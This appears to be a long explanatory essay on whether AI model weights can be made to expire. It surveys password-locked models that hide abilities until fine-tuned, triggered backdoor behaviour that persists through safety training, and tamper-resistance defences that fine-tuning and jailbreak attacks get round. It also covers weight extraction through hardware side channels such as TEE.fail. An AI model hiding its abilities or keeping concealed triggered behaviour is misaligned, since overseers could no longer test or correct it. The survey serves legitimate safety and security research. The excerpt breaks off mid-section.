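The most direct measurements of how little training it takes to recover an ability that a model has been trained to hide come from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which used models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The paper is about safety testing rather than licences. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and a test is misleading if the model has an ability but doesn't show it. The researchers therefore deliberately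 hid abilities in models and checked whether fine-tuning would reveal them.

The researchers trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They did this for five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code, and a small artificial task of applying a series of simple functions. For the code-writing task, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. A date-locked model would work the same way, with an acceptable date as the password.

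The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a complete solution. Explanations of code mistakes improved quickly but never quite matched the model's performance with the password.

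When the researchers locked one model for both programming and mathematics, training it on good answers in only one subject also restored its performance in the other. This was largely true even when each subject had its own password, although the locks were weaker in that version. Someone trying to unlock an expired model might therefore not need examples of everything it could do before the deadline.

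Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without good examples, only marking each of the model's answers right or wrong. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked badly for mathematics when the weaker model was very poor at it, because the locked model then hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. However, a lack of good examples is unlikely to protect an expiry rule, because a customer has had good answers from the model throughout the licence.

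Locking a model from the start of training helped somewhat. In the artificial task, very small models that learned the lock along with everything else took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning. A small number of examples was still enough to unlock them.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect their locks, so their results show how weak an undefended lock is. They also found that a difference in formatting worked much like a password, and that models locked this way were just as easy to unlock. A date in the prompt would probably behave similarly.

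### Surviving safety training

Other research may seem to suggest that a trained-in expiry date would be hard to remove. Researchers have trained models to misbehave when a trigger, such as a certain year, appears in the prompt, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) reports that such behaviour can persist through safety training. If a developer's own safety team can't remove it, one might expect a customer to struggle too.

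Suppose a model refuses all requests from 2027 onwards, and a safety team trains it on prompts that either mention 2026 or contain no date. The model already answers these prompts normally, so there are no refusals for the training to correct. The training therefore does little to change the weights that produce refusals, and the rule survives.

A holder who wants to remove the rule has a much easier job than the safety team, which may not know that there is a trigger, let alone what it is. The holder of an expired model knows that it worked last month, can see it refusing today, and can probably guess that the date is responsible, so they can train the model directly against those refusals. To show that an expiry rule resists removal, a developer would have to test it against people who know about the rule and are trying to remove it.

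### Training against tampering

Some researchers have tried to build models that withstand this kind of deliberate retraining. They measure tamper resistance, which is how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo a trained-in limit by changing the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the main methods, TAR, which was designed to keep models from helping with weapons or other harmful requests.

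TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which may be easy to remove. The training program then repeats these steps:

1. It makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy for a number of steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would have left the copy safer.
4. It also corrects the original for any loss of ordinary ability.

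In symbols, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of *L*(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × *R*(θ),

where *L* measures how unsafe the model is after an attack, *R* measures how much ordinary ability it has lost, and the two λs set the balance between them. Ordinary safety training looks only at the model in its present state. TAR looks at the state the model would be in after someone had tried to change it.

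The results depended heavily on the choice of *L*. With one version, the simulated attacker did very badly for the first few steps and then recovered, because the model had learned only to make the beginning of an attack difficult. A different measure, which rewards the model for being as uncertain as possible about the forbidden material, eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

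SEAM, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to arrange a model's weights so that changes that would improve its harmful answers also make it worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker who keeps making those changes should end up with a model that is not worth using.

Either method could in principle protect an expiry rule by treating answers after the deadline as the harmful behavior, but expiry seems harder. When TAR protects against weapons knowledge, it can damage what the model has learned about that subject and preserve the rest. An expiry rule has to preserve the model's abilities before the deadline and block the same abilities after it. SEAM has a similar problem. Training a model to translate a letter dated 2027 would normally also improve its translation of a letter dated 2026, and SEAM would have to make improving one worsen the other.

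### How the defences held up

These methods have mostly done badly in tests by other researchers. Casper and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In independent attacks on the same kinds of defence, the best result they know of is resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, because a defence can look strong only because the attacker chose poor settings.

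They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit is relevant to expiry too, because an attacker gains nothing by removing the expiry rule if doing so ruins the model. For every model, with or without a defence, at least one attack within this limit raised the score above 0.74.

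TAR did better than most, lowering the worst score on Llama 3 by 0.12. But it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. A customer would be unlikely to pay for a year's use of a model that had been weakened this much to make it stop more reliably at the end.

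Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to each of three models, producing 21 more defended versions. None held up against the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.1, but harmfulness scores after malicious attacks still averaged 0.70 or more. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters and no added defence, were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

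The defences had some effect against a much weaker attack. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, once they had tuned its settings. On another model, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences might help against accidental damage. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so a customer who adapted a date-limited model to their own documents might remove its expiry rule without meaning to.

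A second evaluation, from May 2026, suggests that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM with two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They report that the attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, defence and set of requests. On one set of requests, combining the two attacks against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 28% for TAR.

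Kuo and colleagues also proposed an addition to the defences that lowered the success rates of these attacks by 10% to 20%. They attribute the defences' general weakness to the fact that they suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Both evaluations tested refusals of harmful requests, not date rules. But a date rule also has to leave the knowledge in place, so there is little reason to expect the rule to be harder to remove.

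### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If hidden knowledge is the problem, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with information related to biological weapons. They used public test questions as a stand-in for the dangerous material, so the experiments didn't involve actual weapons instructions.

Their filter first searched each training document for terms from a list. Depending on the version, it then either discarded documents containing at least two of the terms or passed them to a small language model for a closer look. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the fragments of text language models process. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on the biology questions.

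O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the missing knowledge would return by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted substantially. The researchers reported an improvement of more than a factor of ten over defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid one of the other defences.

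Filtering training data has produced some of the best results for any safeguard inside a set of weights, because an attacker can't restore an ability the model never learned and has to teach it instead. For the same reason, filtering can't make a model expire. If a model lacks an ability on 1 January 2027 because of its training data, it also lacked that ability throughout 2026, so the customer would never have had what they licensed.

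Filtering does suit a developer who never wants anyone outside the company to have a certain ability. It might also reduce the need for an expiry date, if the date was meant only to limit the harm from one dangerous subject. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

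A developer could try to combine filtering with a time limit by supplying the filtered-out information separately. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They suggest that a developer who runs such a model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. That database would be a withheld part, but a customer who had a local copy of the model and received the documents could save them, just as they could save a key.

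None of the filtered models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with relevant passages in the prompt, even when the researchers had added a second defence.

### What removal costs

The cost of removing an expiry rule has to be compared with the cost of making the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

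6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is 1.5 million times less. If the original training had cost $30 million in computation, the fine-tuning would cost about $20 at the same rate. Real costs would be somewhat higher, since the holder needs enough hardware to fit the model, some skill and probably several attempts. Still, Casper and colleagues also estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

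An allowance of ten million tokens is far more than the password-locked models needed. Three hundred examples of 500 tokens each come to 150,000 tokens, and far fewer examples were often enough. Ten million is also close to the total implied by the independent tests of tamper resistance. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, each step covered up to about 33,000 tokens, so 300 steps of that size would be roughly 10 million.

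Filtering makes an attack considerably more expensive, but the attack tested on the filtered models was still tiny compared with their original training. It used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original 550 billion. It took around 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which comes to about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The models resisted this attack, so a successful one must cost more, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

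Tamirisa and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the attacks a defence must withstand. They assume that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the original training computation, because the attacker could then train a model without the safeguard instead. They don't say what fraction counts as significant. If it were 1%, the 70-billion-parameter model would have to withstand fine-tuning on about 150 billion tokens. That is more than 4.5 million steps of the size O'Brien and colleagues used, whereas defences in independent tests have held for several hundred steps.

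A commercial developer could settle for a rule that is cheaper to remove, as long as removing it would cost the customer more than renewing the licence or switching to another model. At the prices above, 1% of the original training cost would be $300,000, which is probably excessive for a licence that costs $50,000 a year. If removing the rule took $60,000 worth of computing and expert time, renewal would be cheaper for a single customer. The rule would be much less useful after a leak, because only one holder would have to pay to remove it and could then share the modified model.

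Any target for resistance has to apply to the easiest method available to a holder. That method could be an attack without fine-tuning, one discovered after the developer releases the weights, or distillation, in which a customer uses the model's answers to train another model before the deadline. At present, the easiest way around an expiry rule is to write an earlier year in the system prompt, which takes almost no effort. Stronger resistance in the weights would therefore add little unless the model could get the date from a source that the holder doesn't control.

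## Secure hardware and keys that lapse

Some processors can run a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner. They can also give the program a measure of time that the owner can't adjust. A developer who combines these features can let a customer use a model for a year without giving them a readable copy. This works only if the owner can't extract the secrets stored in the hardware.

### A sealed deployment

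A sealed deployment runs the whole model in a trusted execution environment, whereas Amulet keeps only its secret matrices there. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the processor isolates its registers and caches, the small stores it works from directly, and it encrypts everything it writes to main memory with a temporary key. An administrator who inspects that memory sees only random-looking numbers.

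Even with the memory hidden, a customer who could choose the program in the protected area could run one that saves the weights to a disk. The developer therefore also needs remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which software it is running. When the software starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the program gives a completely different measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a secret attestation key, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

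A sealed deployment with a lease, which is permission to use a key for a short period, works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer. The decryption key stays on a key server.
2. The customer starts the approved inference code in the protected area, and the hardware measures it.
3. The key server sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
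4. The inference code creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one secret. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the challenge and the public key.
5. The server checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificates and the challenge, and looks for the measurement on a list of approved software. If anything fails to match, it sends no key.
6. Otherwise, the server encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it with a lease of, say, 24 hours.
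7. The inference code decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering queries.
8. Before the lease ends, the code repeats steps 3 to 6. If the server refuses to renew, the code stops and erases the key and the weights.

The temporary keys in step 4 ensure that only the program that made the signed statement can read the reply. Without them, a customer could run the approved software on one machine, forward its signed statement from another, and receive the model's key on the second machine.

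Running the model still requires unencrypted weights, as Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference. With secure hardware, the customer running a copy in March still has those weights inside their machine but can't read them.

The final step is technically a stop rule, since the file, the key and the program are all present until the program erases something. It differs from the date checks in ordinary loading software because the customer can't swap in another program without changing the measurement and losing the key. After the erasure, the key becomes a withheld part. The developer has to make sure the code also erases the decrypted weights, which would be as useful to the customer as the key.

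### Where the time comes from

The customer normally controls the computer's clock, so the program in the protected area can't rely on it. The program can use the key server's clock instead. Replays make that server's time stamps unreliable in ordinary software, but secure hardware can block the replays. The chip generates its own random numbers, so an old reply doesn't match a new request. A saved copy of the encrypted memory is useless after a restart because the temporary memory key is gone.

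The program also needs to measure the time between renewals. It can use a counter in the processor that rises at a steady rate, provided the hardware stops the owner from slowing it down or setting it back. An ordinary counter is accurate enough, since an error of 50 parts per million amounts to about four seconds a day.

It matters more that the program counts from its renewal request, because the customer then gains nothing by delaying the server's reply. If the program requests a renewal at 9:00 on Monday and the customer's network holds the reply back until 15:00, counting 24 hours from the reply would give the customer six extra hours.

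A machine that has to work without a connection for a year needs a clock that keeps running when the power is off. That requires a battery or another protected power source, and a way to detect tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, lists real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that hardware-enabled mechanisms might use. It also lists a simpler component, the monotonic counter, which can only go up. A chip can use the counter to detect that a permission is older than the last one it accepted, but not to measure how much time has passed since then.

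How often to repeat attestation is a separate decision. A check at the start of a one-year licence would prove very little about the machine eleven months later. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment from the American research organisation MITRE, has separate parts on the freshness of attestations, the interval between them and continuity after a reboot.

### A lease of 24 hours

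Suppose a customer's software renews a 24-hour lease at 9:00 on Monday, and the developer withdraws permission a minute later. The model keeps working until 9:00 on Tuesday. If the software counts the 24 hours from when it sent the request, the model can keep working for at most 24 hours after permission is withdrawn. A planned expiry can be exact, because the server can set the final lease to end at a chosen time, such as midnight on 31 December.

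The same 24 hours also determine how long customers can keep running if the key server fails. Software that waits until the last minute to renew will stop very soon if its renewal falls during an outage. Most developers would have it renew earlier, perhaps every 12 hours, so that each customer has between 12 and 24 hours left when an outage begins. If the renewal times are evenly spread, half the customers will have stopped 18 hours into the outage, and all of them after 24.

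If leases last *L* hours and are renewed every *r* hours, customers can keep using the model through an outage of *L* − *r* hours, and use can continue for up to *L* hours after a withdrawal. The table assumes renewal halfway through each lease.

| Length of lease | Longest use after withdrawal | Outage that stops nobody | Outage that stops everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | up to 30 minutes | 1 hour |
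| 24 hours | 24 hours | up to 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 days | 30 days | up to 15 days | 30 days |

These figures assume that the customer's machine keeps running. If it restarts during an outage, the key in its memory disappears and the model stays unavailable until the server returns. The software could save the key on disk in a form that only the same chip can decrypt, but then it would need a trustworthy clock after the restart to check whether the lease had ended.

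A bank that uses a model to summarise documents could probably tolerate one-hour leases. A hospital that uses one in its emergency department might insist on 30 days, and a developer worried about misuse would find that hard to accept. Running key servers in several places would make a long outage much less likely, but each extra server is another place where someone could steal the key.

### What developers can buy in 2026

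The necessary hardware is already on sale, under the name confidential computing. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, became available with confidential computing in 2023, and the large cloud companies were promoting the technology for AI a year later. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine), so the approved inference code can run much as it would elsewhere.

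Most of these products protect customers' data rather than the developer's weights. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that runs its models separately for each business customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the aim is to hide customers' data from Cohere itself and from cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the software so that outside auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. The hardware is the same as in a sealed deployment, but here the developer operates the machine and the secret belongs to the customer.

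Demand for the reverse arrangement is growing. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, on Nvidia systems with confidential computing. Lahiri (2026) writes for Microsoft in *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* that organisations need new ways to verify such systems before releasing sensitive data, credentials or models to them.

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is the most explicit attempt to cover the developer's side. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released this open standard in September 2026 as a preview for software developers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that it lets a model's developer decide when and where customers can decrypt the weights, and withdraw access later. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that WCM, unlike existing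 products, protects the model from the customer.

The manifest is a document that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies the model, lists the measurements of approved software and states what evidence the hardware must provide. The developer and the custodian who runs the key server both sign it. The server must also already have a record of which manifest applies. Otherwise a customer could write a more permissive manifest, sign it themselves and submit it instead.

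Siddique describes how expiry works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The program in the protected area must renew its authorisation at set intervals, or stop serving the model and erase its key. This is the lease described above, but the standard leaves some of the hardest parts to whoever installs it, who must connect the rule to the program that answers queries and supply a suitable source of time. Siddique also warns that a change of state in OPAQUE's Python code doesn't prove that a real machine has erased the key from memory.

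He also makes clear that an approved measurement only identifies the software and doesn't show that it is safe. If the developer approves inference code that has an export function, attestation will confirm that the customer is running that code, including the export function. Somebody therefore has to review the program for every way weights or keys could leave it, and repeat the review after each update. Inference software changes often, so this could be a lot of work.

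OPAQUE has published a small demonstration in which a server released a key for a request with an approved measurement and refused a request whose measurement represented altered software. The measurements and the key were made up, and no model or secure hardware was involved. Help Net Security counts 91 public tests, all of which the reference software passes, but they also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor.

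OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That test is more relevant, although OPAQUE designed the standard itself. It shows only that a genuine machine can obtain a key. For expiry, the developer also needs to know whether a determined customer could obtain one on an unprotected machine.

### What TEE.fail exposed

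In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how someone with physical access to a server could do this. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, affects the memory encryption in recent Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek explains that the attacker places a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module to record the traffic between them, which is encrypted but still shows patterns.

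The patterns arise because the encryption is deterministic. In a simplified example, a program stores 5, then 8, then 5 again in the same place in memory, and an observer sees the encrypted values K, R and K. The observer doesn't know that K means 5, but can tell that the first value has returned. Some cryptographic calculations produce sequences of values that depend on a secret key, so enough observations of this kind can reveal the key. Learning secrets from such indirect traces, rather than by breaking the encryption itself, is called a side-channel attack.

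The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), while earlier estimates for this kind of device were around $170,000. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP, even with Ciphertext Hiding, AMD's newest defence against such observation. In some cases they obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines, which a remote server would therefore have trusted.

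With attestation keys from the main processor, they could run an AI workload without any protection and still pass the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing. They didn't need to break open Nvidia's graphics processor. In a sealed deployment, a key server would accept the false attestation and send the model's key to an unprotected area, where the customer could read it.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Both companies treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what these products are meant to resist. This is reasonable for the products' main use. A bank that rents a cloud server mostly worries about other tenants and remote intruders, few of whom can open the machine and attach something to its memory.

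For expiry, however, the potential attacker often owns the server. A customer who runs the model in their own data centre can open the machine as often as they like throughout the licence. The manufacturers' exclusion therefore covers the person the lease is supposed to stop. A customer who rents a machine in someone else's data centre would need help from its staff to open it, so the same chip protects the developer much better there.

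The Hacker News notes that TEE.fail came weeks after two similar attacks that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap. Some attacks work through software alone. The timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's protection, and two 2024 attacks on Intel's. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported that a weakness in how AMD processors checked their microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip, allowed an attacker to load a malicious version.

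Manufacturers can often fix software weaknesses with an update, and a key server can refuse to renew leases on machines that haven't installed it. Leases therefore also give customers a strong reason to install security updates promptly. This doesn't help against TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

### Why one broken machine is enough

Suppose a licensed customer extracts an attestation key from one of their servers. They use it to obtain the model's key on an unprotected machine, then decrypt the weights and save them. The lease's expiry doesn't affect the saved weights, which will still run on any suitable computer years later. The customer can also keep renewing the lease on their other machines, so the key server's records need not show anything unusual.

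Help Net Security points out that the Weight Custody Manifest is limited because a valid signature can't show whether an attestation key is still inside its chip or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

Wide distribution makes a break more likely. If a model runs on *n* machines, and each has an independent probability *p* of someone breaking it during a year, the chance of at least one break is

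1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each machine independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is about 10% for 100 machines and 63% for 1,000. The real probabilities are unknown and wouldn't be independent, because a method that works on one server normally works on others of the same type. But the calculation shows why security that seems good for each machine may be poor for a model with many customers.

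A developer can reduce the risk by registering every permitted machine in advance. The key server would then reject an attestation key from a second-hand server bought for experiments. But registration would not stop a licensed customer from tampering with a registered machine it already owns. The developer could also limit local licences to a few customers it trusts, inspect their data centres, or require them to use machines guarded by a third party. These measures seem likely to help more than a shorter lease, which limits only how long an intact machine can keep running the model.

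If the developer discovers that a key has leaked, it can block that key and encrypt its next model differently. The leak therefore doesn't necessarily endanger future models, only the models the attacker has decrypted.

### Chips that would not run an expired model

All this assumes that nobody decrypts the weights outside the protected area. A more ambitious idea is to build the check into every powerful chip, so that even a leaked plaintext copy could not run on any of them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest this in *Provably Safe Systems* under the name "Mortal AI". A program would have a built-in expiration date, and approved hardware, which would include a clock, would not run it after that date.

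The suggestion is a single sentence in a list of research challenges, but it relies on two ideas that the paper explains at length. The first is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets certain requirements. Such a proof may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. The second is provably compliant hardware, which can be proven to meet a specification. For a graphics processor, the specification would be to run only code with a valid proof.

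Under this scheme, a program with its expiration date removed would no longer meet the requirements, so the proof would fail and the chip would not run it. The same rule would apply to thieves and honest customers, since the check does not depend on how anyone obtained the file. The central argument against expiry assumed that the holder chooses the inference code, and this proposal would restrict that choice on every machine.

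This approach can't be applied directly to today's language models. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful programs with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily. They hope that AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that can be proved safe. Nobody has done this for a large language model. Until someone does, a weaker version would have to use signatures instead of proofs. An approved body would sign the weights together with an end date, and chips would run only signed models whose end date had not passed.

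The paper also describes a "crypto drip", which Tegmark and Omohundro credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A graphics processor would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its machines. If the tokens expired after a short time, the issuer could shut down every AI system that depended on them by stopping the supply.

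### Licensing a chip and recognising a model

O'Gara and colleagues discuss a similar proposal called offline licensing. A chip would contain a cryptographic mechanism that lets it operate only with a valid licence. The licence can be a small signed file, so the chip needn't stay connected to a server. For example, licence number 7 might allow a month of use. The chip would record the number in a monotonic counter and then accept only licences numbered 8 or higher, so the owner couldn't use the same licence twice.

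O'Gara and colleagues say governments might need this if the risks became serious enough, or when dealing with less trusted owners. They see hardware as a promising place for control because chips are physical, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. A few companies also dominate the supply. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced.

But a chip's licence covers the whole chip, so it may not stop one expired model from running. Suppose a company runs three models on the same licensed server, and permission for one of them ends on 31 December. The chip's licence has to continue because the other two models are still allowed. If the chip can't identify which model it is running, it will keep running all three. The issuer could refuse the company's next chip licence as a penalty, but it would first have to find out that the company was still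 using the expired model.

To enforce the date itself, the chip would have to recognise the model. The easiest method is to compare a fingerprint of the weights with a list of expired models. This fails if someone changes even one weight slightly, because the fingerprint changes completely while the model's answers stay practically the same. Fine-tuning also defeats it, since it changes many weights at once. The list would therefore catch only people who hadn't tried to avoid it.

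A chip might check for similar weights instead of identical ones, but the same network can have very different-looking weights, as in the earlier cat and dog example. Large models also run on several chips, each of which holds only some of the weights, and the owner decides how to divide them. A detector would have to be remarkably capable to recognise a disguised piece of a model among all the other tables of numbers that a graphics processor multiplies.

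The remaining choice is a list of permitted models. An altered copy wouldn't be on the list, so altering the weights would no longer help. For the same reason, "Mortal AI" requires a proof from every program instead of searching for forbidden ones. But everyone using the chips would need approval before running a new model, including a student who trained a small network or a company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents.

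Approving only the software wouldn't be enough either, because weights are data. Scientists need general programs that multiply large tables of numbers, and such a program can run a language model if someone supplies the weights. The chip would have to control the data too, or block these general programs. Either rule would make the chip much less useful for weather forecasting, engineering and other work unrelated to language models.

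### Models made for particular hardware

Another approach is to make the model itself depend on the hardware, as with the hardware-specific models in MIRI's letter to the US government. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with two kinds of lock.

One kind of lock makes the model work badly after quantisation, the storage of weights at lower precision. A holder whose machine is too small for the full model would normally rely on quantisation to run it. The other kind ties the model to characteristics of a particular chip, such as the number of clock cycles it needs for certain operations. The researchers reported that the locks added little overhead on the intended hardware and considerably restricted use on other hardware.

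The stated aim is to make unauthorised use inconvenient, and the results seem best understood that way. A lock against quantisation doesn't affect someone with enough memory to run the model unquantised. If a model depends on how a certain chip behaves, a skilled holder may be able to imitate that behaviour in software or adjust the weights by further training. A stronger lock could use a secret inside each chip, but it would then depend on withholding that secret, which the holder could try to extract, as researchers did with attestation keys in TEE.fail.

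These locks don't contain an expiry date, but they could support expiry if a developer combined them with offline licensing. The model would then work only on certain chips, and those chips would stop working when their licence ended. A leaked copy would be useless to anyone without a licensed chip. Both the lock and the licensing would have to remain secure, and the developer would have to prepare the lock before the weights leaked.

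### The chips that already exist

Rules built into future chips don't affect chips already in use. This matters more for running an old model than for training a leading one. O'Gara and colleagues write that developers typically train frontier models on very large clusters, for example more than 100,000 H100s. A group with a handful of unrestricted chips couldn't compete with clusters of that size.

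Running a model takes far less hardware. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section fits into about 40 gigabytes at reduced precision, and one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single chip from a cluster of 100,000 could run it. The model can also run more slowly on ordinary Intel server processors, and nobody proposes licensing all of those.

For the largest models, which need many chips at once, the rule could plausibly become effective after ten or fifteen years, as unrestricted chips wear out. But hardware usually improves as a model ages towards its expiry. A model that needs an expensive data-centre chip in 2026 may run on a good desktop computer in 2036. Rules for only the most powerful chips would then not cover it, and rules for desktop computers would affect far more people.

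Attackers could also tamper with the new chips. O'Gara and colleagues think the mechanisms might have to withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and call for more research on tamper protection. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that erase their secret keys when sensors detect tampering, and even fuses that disable the hardware. They acknowledge that an enemy could deliberately trigger these defenses to disable machines. Breaking a single restricted chip would again be enough to run a leaked model, but the attacker would have to keep that chip or break another for each additional machine. This is an advantage over a sealed deployment, where breaking one machine lets the attacker use the weights anywhere.

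### Surveillance and central control

A system that decides which models may run also gives information and power to whoever controls it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and that companies may fear for their trade secrets. Offline licensing could be fairly discreet, because the issuer needs to know only which chip the licence is for. Recognising models requires much more information, because somebody has to keep the list of permitted models, and the approval process could reveal what each company was working on.

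The power to stop chips may worry people more than the loss of privacy. An official who stopped issuing short-lived tokens could shut down a dangerous system within hours, but could do the same to the systems of a newspaper or a foreign hospital. A technical failure at the issuer would affect every system that relied on the tokens, in the same way as the key-server outage described above. Countries that import their chips would have good reason to object if the issuer were abroad.

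Tegmark and Omohundro accept considerable inconvenience and expense because they think human survival may be at stake. They ask how much of the world's $105 trillion annual economy would be worth spending on survival, and mention sums of $1 trillion and $50 trillion. Someone who shares their estimate of the danger may find central control of chips tolerable, but it would be far out of proportion for a developer who only wants customers to renew their licences.

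O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They want researchers to prepare tools now that governments can later choose whether to use, since changes to chips take a long time to reach the market. They also suggest that reliable monitoring might reduce the need for broad export controls, because a government that could tell where chips were and how they were being used would have less reason to ban sales to a country.

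American legislators have concentrated on the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled advanced chips. That could help the government find smuggled hardware, and some of the same security components might later support licensing. But location verification doesn't identify the model on a chip or check whether permission to run it has ended.

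## Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by never giving anyone the weights. It keeps them on servers it owns or rents, and users send text to the model and get text back. To make the model expire, the developer stops answering. A request goes roughly like this:

1. The user's program sends a prompt, the name of the model it wants, and a key that identifies the user's account.
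2. The developer's server checks whether that account may use that model today.
3. If so, the server passes the prompt to the machines that hold the weights, which compute a reply. Filters may inspect both the prompt and the reply.
4. The server sends back the reply.

The date check in step 2 works because the developer controls the clock, the program and the weights, so a user who alters their own software still has no model to run. The check itself is no more sophisticated than the one in a licensed loading program. The developer can also change the date later, set a different one for each customer, or cut off a single account. The per-prompt permissions described earlier offer similar control, but with them the customer's machine does the computing.

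### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic had to use this kind of switch at very short notice in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

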